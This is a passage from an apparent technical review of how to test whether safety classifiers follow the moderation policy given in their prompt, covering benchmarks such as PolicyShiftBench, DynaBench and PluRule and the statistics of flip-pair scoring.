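A random sample of 300 would contain few if any items from rare categories, so it is often better to draw a fixed number of items from each category and weight the results by category size. The next table uses real category sizes and invented double-labelling results.

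| Label under Llama Guard's policy | Items in the dataset | Items sampled | Different label under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 50 | 5 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 50 | 2 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 50 | 40 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 50 | 48 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 50 | 10 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 50 | 40 |
| None (safe) | 7,228 | 50 | 2 |

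Multiplying each category's size by its share of changed labels and summing the results gives about 4,301 disagreements in 13,997 items, or 30.7%. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval is about 26% to 35%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Criminal Planning and the safe items, so extra labelling should go to those two groups.

The direction of the disagreements also matters. In this example, about 93% of them are items that Llama Guard's policy forbids and OpenAI's permits, so a classifier that simply became more lenient would get many of them right. Adding ordinary insults, which only OpenAI's policy forbids, would make leniency less successful.

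Annotators also make mistakes, which look like disagreements between policies. Relabelling some items under the same policy shows how common these mistakes are. Relabelling a few hundred of OpenAI's 1,680 items would also give the disagreement rate needed to interpret Llama Guard's 0.010 gain on that set.

### Unseen labels in earlier research

Researchers tested text classifiers on categories absent from their training data before policy-conditioned safety classifiers existed. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) distinguishes two settings. With partly unseen labels, the model trains on some of a task's categories and must then choose among those and new ones, which can show whether it favours the categories it was trained on. With fully unseen labels, the model gets no labelled examples for the task and is given the categories only at test time.

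GoLLIE, a model that Sainz and colleagues described in 2023, is closer to a classifier that is given a policy. It extracts items such as names and events from text according to annotation guidelines in the prompt, and its developers tested it on datasets whose guidelines were not in its training data. During training, they sometimes replaced category names with placeholders, which pushed the model to use the definitions.

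Those tasks differ from moderation because a model seldom has a strong prior on whether a phrase belongs to a newly defined type of event, but it usually has one on whether a threat is acceptable. A safety classifier that ignores the policy can therefore still easily handle a category that is fully unseen in Yin, Hay and Roth's sense.

### Stricter and looser versions of one policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues, who developed CoPE, built their own test by moving policy boundaries. For each of seven subjects, they wrote a moderate seed policy and four variants ranging from highly permissive to extremely strict, which gave five levels of strictness, each worded differently. They made a policy stricter by adding forbidden categories and narrowing the exceptions, and looser by doing the opposite.

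For some subjects, the developers also made three to five small edits to each level, such as removing two protected groups from a hate-speech policy while keeping a third. This produced roughly 15 to 25 variants for each of these subjects, and the developers relabelled the same content under each variant.

A classifier could still handle the five strictness levels by using the shortcut with a movable cut-off. The small edits rule out this shortcut when two variants cross, for example when each protects a group that the other leaves out. The published results pool the variants within each subject, so they don't show whether CoPE did as well on crossing variants as on those that were only stricter or looser.

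| Subject (F1, %) | CoPE-A-9B | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma-9B | LlamaGuard3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 73 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | not reported |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | not reported | not reported |

CoPE's lead varies by subject. GPT-4o matched CoPE on self-harm but found only 17% of harassment violations, with no false alarms. CoPE's own score was also lowest on harassment, and its developers couldn't tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or a harder subject.

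The variants held out for the test usually resemble variants in the training data. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect the model to handle any position between the extremes it trained on, and their test addresses that claim. The test gives little information about how the model would handle a subject outside the seven.

The gaps in the table are unfortunate for the same reason. The developers calculated scores for LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma on subjects outside those models' taxonomies, but left them out because they were so poor that including them "seemed unfair". Those scores would have shown how a classifier with a fixed taxonomy handles a policy on a subject it was not trained on.

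### New subject areas

If the test taxonomy covers a new subject, the classifier has no closely related training policies to rely on, but it can often still use its general sense of harm. For example, in *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained the image classifier SafeVision on a dataset with nine unsafe categories and a safe one, then tested it on eight categories that they describe as new: Alcohol, Bloody, Bullying, Cocaine, Fire, Guns, Gambling and Cults.

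Several of these are close to the training categories. Guns and Cocaine fall under the trained category Weapons_Substance_Abuse, Bloody is close to Violence, and many pictures of fires would fit Disasters_Emergencies. Alcohol is a named category in the developers' other dataset, the VisionHarm-C benchmark. Gambling and Cults are the most distant from the training categories, so their scores would be better evidence of whether the classifier follows the policy in its prompt than an average over all eight.

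Each model in the comparison received a written policy and four text examples. The 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision performed about as well as two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2_5-26B, and much better than two specialised classifiers, LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3. This result suggests that SafeVision's training had not destroyed the base model's ability to handle other categories. It is weaker evidence that SafeVision followed the definitions, since a model could recognise cocaine as a safety problem without them.

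Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision with examples ranging from a bare category name to a detailed explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model improved with more detail, but the 2-billion-parameter model did poorly with every format. They found that the smaller model tended to fall back on its trained categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

VisionHarm-C, which has 2,863 images and 15 categories, also tests split categories. It splits the training data's single Sexual category into Adult, Woman Breast, Sex Organ, Adult Cartoon and Sexy. A correct answer must name the category, not just identify the image as unsafe. SafeVision's accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o and 47.5% for Llama Guard 3. SafeVision led GPT-4o by only 1.1 points on UnsafeBench, which other researchers built, but by 13.7 points on another outside dataset.

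For text, the largest collection of new subjects is *POLY-GUARD*. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built it from more than 150 policies in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU's AI Act. They extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules, then used language models to generate more than 100,000 items. Each unsafe item breaks a particular rule and has a safe counterpart, also written by a model, on the same topic but with the harmful intent reversed.

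These pairs test whether a classifier can distinguish a harmful request about insider trading from an innocent one. They are less suitable for testing whether it uses the policy, because it can often get the answer from the harmful intent alone. For example, WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, has no place for a policy in its prompt, yet it had an F1 of 86.5% in finance and 76.4% in law. The best F1 in finance was 90.4%, from IBM's Granite Guardian 3B.

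Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5% in cybersecurity but 6.0% on items based on the EU's data-protection regulation (GDPR). Kang and colleagues attribute such contrasts to specialisation, meaning that each of the 19 classifiers they tested does well in some domains and badly in others. Their dataset is useful for finding gaps in a classifier's coverage. To test with it whether a classifier follows the policy in its prompt, one would have to put each domain's rules in the prompt and compare the result with a run without them.

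### Rules that contradict ordinary moderation

CoSApien, a test set by Zhang and colleagues, consists of settings in which the usual assumptions about safety may not hold. For example, a game might allow slurs, and a film company or law firm might need graphic descriptions of violence. These permissions can contradict the taxonomy a classifier was trained on.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used CoSApien and a second set, DynaGuardrail. DynaGuardrail's four policies cover general AI safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. They fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard's safety data with labels alone, and another with written reasoning before each label.

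| Model | F1 on DynaGuardrail | F1 on CoSApien |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.604 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no safety fine-tuning | 0.746 | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on labels | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with reasoning | 0.876 | 0.882 |

Fine-tuning on safety labels raised the score on DynaGuardrail by 0.125 but made no real difference on CoSApien. Adding reasoning hardly helped on DynaGuardrail but raised the score on CoSApien by 0.064, about three times the standard deviation of the reasoning model's score across repeated runs. Sreedhar and colleagues reasonably attribute this pattern to the overlap between DynaGuardrail's policies and the training taxonomy.

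WildGuard's score of 0.755 on CoSApien is still high for a classifier that can't take the policy as input. Many items must have the same label under CoSApien's policies as under ordinary moderation, so the average score understates the effect of the permissions.

In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user celmore25 reported testing an unusual ban. They gave the model two custom categories, "Politics" and "Competitors of JP Morgan". In the test conversation, a customer who had asked a chatbot about savings rates then asked about doing the same with Goldman Sachs. Llama Guard 2 labelled the message safe, although it arguably breaks the rule against engaging with competitors.

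The scores in the thread come from a reply by a member of Meta's Llama organisation. With the original prompt, the model put the probability of "unsafe" at 0.020. A more explicit rule that banned any mention of competitors and named Goldman Sachs as a possible one raised it to 0.148. Even adding a note that the conversation did engage with a competitor raised it only to 0.202, far below 0.5. One message can't establish an error rate, but the member acknowledged that the model might generalise poorly to categories far from ordinary content moderation.

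DynaBench tests such rules on a larger scale. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with the DynaGuard classifiers. Its 543 test items are conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a policy that the chatbot must follow. The policies contain up to 91 rules, with a median of 10, and none of the individual rules appears in the training set. Some policies forbid language that standard harm taxonomies allow, and others permit language that those taxonomies might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

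The table compares each model's average F1 on six ordinary safety benchmarks with its F1 on DynaBench, in percent.

| Model | Six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0 | 38.2 |

GuardReasoner and DynaGuard score almost the same on the ordinary benchmarks but differ by 51 points on DynaBench, a gap that a buyer would have no reason to expect from the ordinary scores alone. WildGuard did well on Poly-Guard's finance items without a policy but scored 20.9% on DynaBench, so recognizing harm in general helps little with DynaBench's rules.

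The table doesn't measure exactly how well each model follows a policy. Hoover and colleagues put all the rules for LlamaGuard3 into a single custom category called "Policy Violations", and this unfamiliar format may have lowered the model's score. GuardReasoner scored 51.1% when it answered without reasoning first, so how a model produces its answer also affects its score. The highest scores are less impressive than they look if about half of the conversations contain violations, because flagging every conversation would then give an F1 of 67%.

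DynaGuard's score is also limited because its test resembles its training data. The rules in the test are new, but the same team designed both, and the policies and conversations have a similar form. DynaGuard also did poorly when Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted the violated rules, so a classifier can score high on unfamiliar rules and still tend to flag content that no rule forbids.

### Are odd rules a fair test?

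One of DynaBench's example rules tells a chatbot to connect a user to customer service once the user has said "representative" four times, but not before. A classifier could understand this rule and still miscount. DynaBench also has items that need several steps of inference or combine long policies with long conversations. It's fair to object that failures on such items reveal weak general instruction following and have little to do with moderation.

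General difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, though. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no safety fine-tuning, scored 60.7% on DynaBench, well above the specialised classifiers built for ordinary harm categories. Hoover and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-4B on standard safety data only. Its F1 rose from 41.0% to 79.6% on WildGuard's benchmark, but only from 26.7% to 33.3% on DynaBench. Learning to detect ordinary harms did little to help the model apply unfamiliar rules, which is what an operator with unusual rules needs it to do.

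Moderators also enforce many rules unrelated to harm. Volunteers on Reddit write rules for their own communities, and *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) uses separate classes for rules about a post's format and rules about its tags. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) cites earlier work that sorted Reddit's norms into those shared by all communities (such as the norm against hate speech), those shared by certain groups of communities, and those specific to one community.

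PluRule is a benchmark built from such community rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) describes each item as a pair of comments from the same Reddit discussion, one that broke a named rule and one that counts as compliant. The model must identify the broken rule or answer that none was broken. Mazzoni and Failla could retrieve 2,829 of the 2,834 pairs in the test set. Civility and hate speech, which are close to standard harm categories, account for only 19% of the retrieved pairs. The rest involve other rules, including those on self-promotion, spoilers, titles, reposts and memes.

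Answering "no rules broken" every time gives an accuracy of 50%. The best published result for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have replaced, was 57.7%, even with the surrounding discussion and images as context. Its accuracy was 69% on civility rules, 53% on hate speech, 45% on titles and 30% on location-based rules.

A model can score low on PluRule even if it reads the rules. It can't apply a rule about karma, the score Reddit members earn from votes, unless it is given the commenter's score. Moderators also interpret their rules in ways that aren't written down. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that selects an answer from a fixed list, first with only the written rules and then with five earlier decisions from the same community added. The earlier decisions raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%, and the answer choices were the same rules both times.

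Real rules are therefore unusual enough to produce a high disagreement rate, but they can be hard to apply for reasons unrelated to reading the policy. The objection is right about rules that mainly test counting or long chains of inference, and a benchmark should report those results separately. The best rules for testing policy reading are ones that an operator would plausibly use and that a person can apply from the content alone. Hoover and colleagues mention that Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. A standard harm taxonomy would not include a ban on offering refunds, but the airline had an obvious reason to want one, and a reader can usually tell whether a chatbot's reply offers a refund.

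## Testing the same content under policies that disagree

Suppose an airline's chatbot offers a refund to a customer whose flight was cancelled. The reply breaks a policy that bans all refund offers but complies with a policy that allows them for cancelled flights. The reply and the two policies make a flip pair, which is one piece of content shown under two policies that require opposite labels. The pair score is the share of flip pairs on which a classifier gets both labels right.

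A test built from flip pairs contains only items on which the two policies disagree.

### What a pair score can show

A deterministic, policy-blind classifier will give the airline's reply the same label under both policies, and that label is correct under only one of them. On a set of flip pairs, its accuracy is therefore exactly 50% and its pair score is 0, however well it recognizes harm in general.

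A blind classifier whose output varies from run to run can get both labels right by luck. Suppose it blocks content with probability r, independently each time. It gets a pair right if it blocks under one policy (probability r) and passes under the other (probability 1 − r), so its expected pair score is r(1 − r). This peaks at 25% when r = 0.5. If r differs between items, the expected score is the average of r(1 − r), which still can't exceed 25%. Expected accuracy remains 50%, because (r + 1 − r)/2 = 0.5.

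The table gives the expected results, in percent, on a test set in which half the items are violations.

| Share of items blocked at random | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 9 |
| 33 | 50 | 40 | 22 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 50 | 64 | 9 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 | 0 |

A pair score of 15% or 20% therefore does not prove that a classifier read the policy. On a small test, luck can also push the score above 25%. With 100 pairs, the standard error at 25% is about 4 points, so a score of 33% is possible.

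The last row shows that a useless classifier can have a respectable F1. Blocking everything gives a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50, for an F1 of 66.7%.

Counting the pairs on which both labels are wrong helps to distinguish a classifier that reads the policy from one that gets pairs right by luck. Let s be the share of pairs with both labels right, w the share with both wrong, and a the accuracy over all the labels. The remaining pairs have one right label each, so a = s + (1 − s − w)/2, which gives s − w = 2a − 1. A classifier that ignores the policy and labels at random gets both labels wrong as often as it gets both right, so s − w is zero on average. If s and w are both 20%, the classifier did no better than random labeling. If s is 20% and w is 0, it changed its label correctly on a fifth of the pairs and kept the same label on all the others.

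Even a classifier that follows the policy will have a pair score below 100%. If it is right 93% of the time and its errors are independent, its pair score will be 0.93², or about 86%.

### PolicyShiftBench step by step

PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark for image classifiers that *PolicyShiftGuard* introduced in July 2026, uses flip pairs on a larger scale. Its developers built it in four steps:

1. They chose seven risk categories: nudity and sexual content; violence, hate and self-harm; regulated goods such as drugs and alcohol; brands and copyright; cultural and religious sensitivity; privacy; and text inside images.
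2. For each category, they wrote three to five policies based on realistic scenarios, such as a social network, a children's channel, a medical archive or a games shop. This gave 28 policies.
3. Each prompt combines seven policies, one from each category. An image is a violation if any of the seven forbids it. The classifier must answer "true" and name a violated category, or answer "false".
4. They selected images near the boundaries between policies. The final set has 265 images, each with 7.55 different prompts on average, for a total of 2,000 items. Half of the items are violations, and all but three of the images appear with both labels.

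The developers produced the correct labels by applying fixed rules to a list of facts about each image, such as whether it shows beef or a licence plate. They published the rules, so anyone can work out the labels for an image whose facts are known. The table shows the labels for three invented photographs under three of the benchmark's policies on cultural and religious sensitivity.

| Photograph | Halal/Kosher Compliance | India Friendly | Japanese Traditional |
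|---|---|---|---|
| A plate of pork chops | violation | no violation | no violation |
| A grilled steak | no violation | violation | no violation |
| A tattooed arm | no violation | no violation | violation |

The Halal/Kosher policy forbids pork and alcohol. The Indian policy forbids beef, offensive gestures and acts that break cultural taboos, such as passing an object with the left hand. The pork chops therefore form a flip pair. A classifier gets the pair right if it answers "true" with the Halal/Kosher policy in the prompt and "false" with the Indian one.

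The other six policies in the prompt must permit the photograph in both cases. One of the privacy policies, written for a bank's identity check, permits only images that show an identity document or a bank card. If both prompts included that policy, the photograph of pork chops would be a violation in both, and the two prompts would not form a pair.

### The rule for counting pairs

PolicyShiftBench's version of the pair score is the Policy Shift Score. The developers group items that have the same image and the same target category. Within each group, they form every pair of items with opposite correct labels, and count a pair as right only if the model labeled both items correctly. A group's score is the share of its pairs that are right, and the final score is the average over all groups with at least one pair.

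Suppose an image appears under two policies that forbid it and three that permit it. These make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If the model is right under both forbidding policies but only one of the permitting ones, it gets 2 × 1 = 2 pairs right, and the group scores 33%. In general, a group's score is the share of violations the model catches multiplied by the share of permitted cases it allows. A model that gives the same answer under every policy in the group scores 0.

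Averaging over groups keeps an image with many policies from dominating the result, but the score can then differ from the share of pairs the model gets right. If a second image has one pair and the model gets it right, the average over the two groups is 67%, although the model got 3 of the 7 pairs (43%) right. The chance levels are the same under either method because every pair has the same expected score.

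### How existing models score

The table gives results from *PolicyShiftGuard*, in percent, for models that its developers did not train. Each result is averaged over the benchmark's two halves. One half uses policies that also appear in the developers' training data, and the other uses held-out policies. This difference matters only for the developers' own models.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Pair score |
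|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, has the second-highest F1 and nearly the lowest pair score among the models. It blocks most content, and on the half of the benchmark that uses the developers' training policies, its 50.0% accuracy and 65.9% F1 are almost exactly what a classifier would get by blocking everything. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety classifier, also has a high F1 and a low pair score.

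Llama Guard 4 instead flags too few items. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about one in nine. Flagging at random at that rate would give a pair score of about 10%. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, which suggests that it almost always gives the same content the same label when the policy changes.

The test set-up may be partly responsible. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard 4 judges content by its built-in categories unless the user replaces them through a setting in the software that runs the model. If PolicyShiftBench supplied its policies as ordinary text and left the built-in categories in place, the model may have applied the wrong policy because it was instructed to.

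Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the ambiguous case. A classifier that blocked a third of the items at random would have an F1 of 40% and a pair score of 22%, close to Claude's 39.8% and 18.8%. Claude's accuracy of 57.3% doesn't settle the question. A classifier that ignores the policy is guaranteed to get 50% on flip pairs only if each image appears equally often with each label, and PolicyShiftBench doesn't balance its images this way.

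The results by category show how large the effect can be. Qwen3.5-0.8B passed nearly every image, so its accuracy in each category is close to the share of non-violating items. On the half with the training policies, its accuracy was 17.4% for the 386 nudity items and 100% for the items about brands and text. A blind classifier that blocked the nudity items and passed everything else would therefore get about 76% of this half right, if none of those images also appeared under another category. It would be more accurate than any existing model on the same items, but its pair score would be 0.

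GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview score well above the 25% limit for a blind classifier, so the policy text must affect many of their decisions. They are still far from reliable. People who judged the items without seeing the correct labels were right 88% of the time on one half and 90% on the other, which would give a pair score of about 79% if their errors were independent.

Larger models did better. The pair score of the Qwen2.5-VL family rose from 2.4% at 3 billion parameters to 4.8% at 7 billion, 9.4% at 32 billion and 27.4% at 72 billion. Reasoning before answering raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6% to 29.8%, but it also raised the average time per decision from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds, which is too slow for many of the ways platforms would use a classifier.

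The bank's identity-check policy produced some of the largest differences between models. It forbids selfies, landscapes and pictures of food, which a model judging by general harm would allow. On the 150 privacy items in the held-out half, where this is the only privacy policy tested, Llama Guard 4 classified 4.7% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 17.3%, GPT-5.4 51.3% and Gemini 92.0%. These items affect accuracy and F1 but barely affect the pair score, because nearly all of them have the same correct label.

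### Strictness as a shortcut

Flip pairs rule out a classifier that ignores its policy, but they don't rule out the shortcut with a movable cut-off, which takes nothing from the policy except how strict it sounds. That shortcut can get every flip pair right when one policy forbids everything the other forbids and more.

In the half of PolicyShiftBench that uses the training policies, the published rules for violence, regulated goods, culture, privacy and text are each ordered this way, from loose to strict. The descriptions also indicate how strict each policy is. For example, the loosest policy on violence has the principle "Minimal Intervention", and the strictest is called "Zero Tolerance". Only the nudity policies cross, meaning that each of two policies forbids something the other permits. For instance, the policy for a lingerie shop permits displays of sex toys and forbids nudity in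 classical art, while the general social-media policy does the reverse.

Pairs that flip in opposite directions, like the pork chops and the steak, can close this gap. The pork chops photograph violates the Halal/Kosher policy but not the Indian one, while the steak photograph violates the Indian policy but not the Halal/Kosher one. A classifier that responds only to how strict a policy is gets at most one of these two pairs right, so its pair score on a set of such mirrored pairs can't exceed 50%.

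The held-out half of PolicyShiftBench has crossing policies on culture and on violence. For violence, a news archive permits real bloodshed but not fictional gore, and a games shop does the reverse. The published pair scores combine ordered and crossing policies, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5.4's 45.5% or Gemini's 50.6% comes from following the particular rules and how much from responding to the policy's tone.

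SafeEditBench, an earlier image benchmark from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), labels the same 62 pairs of images under five policies deliberately ordered from most permissive to most restrictive. The share of images labelled unsafe rises from 0% under the loosest policy to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. A classifier that can rank images by harm and recognise how strict a policy sounds could do well on much of this benchmark.

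### Errors that have nothing to do with the policy

A model can use the policy correctly and still get a low pair score. Suppose a photograph shows a car with a small, legible licence plate, and one privacy policy forbids licence plates while another permits them. A model that overlooks the plate will pass the photograph under both policies and get the pair wrong, even if it applies both policies correctly to what it detects. If it overlooks the decisive detail in 20% of images and makes no other mistakes, its pair score is 80%.

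The tester can check whether the model sees the detail by asking about it separately, with no policy in the prompt, and then compute a second pair score from only the images in which the model found it. The tester can also vary the image and hold the policy fixed. Each pair in SafeEditBench consists of an unsafe image and an edited copy that differs only in the offending part, such as a weapon changed into a camera. If a model can tell the two apart under one policy but doesn't change its label when the policy changes, the problem is probably not that it failed to see the detail.

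Pairs that vary the content can't replace flip pairs, though, because a classifier that ignores the policy can often choose correctly just by judging which item is more harmful in general, as with Poly-Guard's matched items. For example, it can choose correctly between an insult and a polite reply in the Reddit comment pairs that Mazzoni and Failla used.

Wrong labels also lower scores. Reviewers judged 95% of the PolicyShiftBench labels they checked to be reasonable. If the other 5% are wrong and the errors are independent, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on about 10% of the pairs.

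A pair score also doesn't estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use, because the developers chose images near the boundaries between policies, and most of a platform's traffic is far from those boundaries. Suppose an operator's policy disagrees with ordinary moderation on 5% of posts, and a classifier is right on 60% of those posts and 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94.2%, which may satisfy the operator. But if the operator wrote the policy specifically to change how that 5% is handled, the pair score is more useful than overall accuracy.

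### Tests on text

PolicyShiftBench covers only still images, and its English policies explicitly list what they block and allow. The closest counterpart for text is *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026). One of its two tasks has 2,000 texts, each labelled under four sets of rules, one each for comments on a live news broadcast, chat during an esports match, shopping reviews and discussion on a coding platform. Each set allows everything it doesn't forbid.

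The rules for shopping reviews forbid all insults but don't cover prejudice against a nationality, while the coding platform forbids that prejudice but allows insults unless they concern someone's appearance. Both kinds of text are common in the data, so GMP contains the texts needed for mirrored flip pairs.

However, Dong and colleagues report F1 and precision separately for each rule set, which can't show whether a model changed its label on a given text. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on shopping reviews and 0.51 on esports chat, where the rules permit most insults. They suggest that models may be reacting to offensive words more than to the rules. This is plausible, but precision also falls when violations are rarer. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of everything else has a precision of 0.90 if half the texts are violations and 0.50 if a tenth are. The esports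 rules forbid much less than the shopping rules, so some of the drop would have happened even if the model applied both sets equally well. A pair score, calculated from the same outputs, would not have this problem.

On GMP, reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 across the four rule sets from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised F1 by an average of 0.03 across six models.

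In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) compared each model's decisions under a policy with its decisions without one. They first asked two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whether to remove each of 500 social-media posts and 500 health claims, without giving any criteria. They then asked again under a permissive policy and under a restrictive one. Their main measure is the share of initially removed items that the model allowed under the permissive policy, and the share of initially allowed items that it removed under the restrictive one.

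The lowest result was for Llama on health claims, where the restrictive policy led it to remove only 10.2% of the claims it had allowed without a policy. Much of this inaction is correct, because the restrictive policy still allows claims that mainstream medicine supports. It is more worrying that Llama removed only 17.2% of the previously allowed claims that the dataset marks as false. Even this may not be a failure to read the policy, since a model that lacks the knowledge to recognize a false claim will also classify it as permitted, just as a model can misclassify a photograph because it missed a detail.

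The hate-speech posts give a cleaner comparison. The dataset labels 200 of them as offensive but not hateful. The permissive policy allows these posts and the restrictive policy forbids them, so each is a flip pair. Under the permissive policy, Llama allowed 67.0% of the offensive posts it had removed without a policy, and Mistral allowed 81.8% of those it had removed.

Mistral's apparent advantage over Llama does not extend to posts classed as hate speech, which should stay removed under both policies. Mistral allowed 55.0% of those it had previously removed, compared with 23.3% for Llama. Barreto and colleagues count these reversals as successes, but they are mistakes under their own mapping from classes to labels. Mistral seems to have become more lenient about everything, as a model would if it responded mainly to the policy's tone.

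### Rewording the policy

Flip pairs test whether a classifier changes its label when the rules change. The tester also rewords the policy without changing its rules and counts how many labels change, to test whether the classifier keeps its labels.

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues did this in *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), with playlist requests from users of a music platform. GPT-4o-mini had to assign each request to one of five kinds of violation, such as hate or self-harm, or to none. The researchers wrote five variants of the original policy: one with different punctuation, one with bullet points and sections, one more concise, one more verbose, and one phrased for human annotators. They ran each version five times.

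The version with bullet points had the highest accuracy and the verbose one the lowest. Writing the policy in a data format such as XML or JSON also changed the accuracy. The repunctuated and concise versions had nearly the same accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but Palla and colleagues found that they produced different labels for some requests and that their accuracy differed by category.

Two versions of a policy can produce the same accuracy but different decisions on many requests. If each version is wrong on 21% of the requests and the errors don't overlap, one version is right and the other wrong on 42% of them. A team that edits its policy for clarity and sees no change in accuracy could still have changed the outcome for many users. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes this sensitivity as an obstacle to consistent enforcement, and presents a system in which operators change the labels of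 stored precedents when a policy changes.

Two checks make a rewording test easier to interpret. The tester can run the identical policy twice to see how many labels change by chance, then compare that number with how many change after rewording. People should also label a sample under both versions, because a shorter policy may have lost an exception or a longer one may have gained a condition, which would make some of the changed labels correct.

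The rewording test also helps show whether a model gets flip pairs right by accident, which the pair score alone does not. Random guessing would make a model's accuracy on 1,000 items vary by roughly 1 to 1.5 points between runs. Llama Guard 4's accuracy on each half of PolicyShiftBench varied by 0.1 points and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's by less than 0.05, so these models weren't guessing randomly. But a model that always gives the same label for the same prompt can still get some pairs right by accident if irrelevant features of the prompt, such as its length or the order of its clauses, affect the label. This is because the two prompts in a flip pair differ in wording as well as in meaning.

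The rewording test measures how many flip pairs a model gets right by accident. Suppose a model blocks an item with probability r under any randomly chosen wording, whatever the policy means. Two rewordings of the same policy then produce different labels with probability 2r(1 − r), and the model gets a flip pair right with probability r(1 − r). The pair score expected by accident is therefore half the share of labels that change under rewording, as long as the rewordings differ from each other about as much as the two policies in a flip pair do.

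| Classifier | Pair score | Same label after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the policy and always gives the same answer | 0% | 100% |
| Reacts to wording but not to meaning, blocking half the time | 25% | 50% |
| Reads the policy and is right 93% of the time | 86% | 87% |

Wording alone could explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's pair score of 18.8% only if rewording the policies changed about 38% of its labels. If rewording changed 5%, wording would explain about 2.5 points of the score, and the rest would have to come from the policies' rules or strictness.

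## Deciding the correct label under a new policy

A tester who puts a new policy in the prompt also needs new labels, because the policy determines which labels are correct. Reusing an existing dataset's labels takes less work, but they follow the original annotators' rules, which outsiders seldom know. *CoPE-A*, a model card that Zentropi last updated in December 2024, gives this as the reason the company tested its classifier mostly on its own data. For five of their seven subjects, Chakrabarti and colleagues found no outside dataset with published labelling guidelines.

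Suppose annotators received only the instruction "label hate speech", and most of them counted insults against immigrants as hate speech. A tester then reuses their labels with a policy that doesn't list immigrants as a protected group. A classifier that follows the policy permits those insults and is marked wrong each time, while one that ignores the policy but shares the annotators' idea of hate speech is marked right. The tester would be counting a mismatch between the policy and the annotators' unstated rule as the first classifier's error.

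Labels from a live platform can mislead in the same way. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* introduced ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that the researchers labelled by hand under Bluesky's published definitions. They judged as unsafe only 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had flagged, along with 34.6% of similar posts that it had not flagged. If a tester took Bluesky's decisions as correct, a classifier that agreed with the researchers on every post would score 83.7% on the flagged posts and 65.4% on the others. Some of the unflagged posts may have escaped review, so a missing flag doesn't mean that Bluesky considered the post acceptable.

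### CoPE: two wordings of one policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted policies clear enough that independent readers would assign the same labels. They call their method of writing and labelling such policies "Binocular Labeling":

1. The team writes a policy by hand. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in different words with the same meaning, and the team tidies the result.
2. SafetyKit, the moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same content under each wording.
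3. The team sets aside the items whose two labels match and reads the rest. For each mismatch, it keeps the label that fits the original wording better.
4. The team revises the policy to remove the ambiguities behind the mismatches, then repeats the process until the labels from the two wordings agree with an F1 above 0.9.
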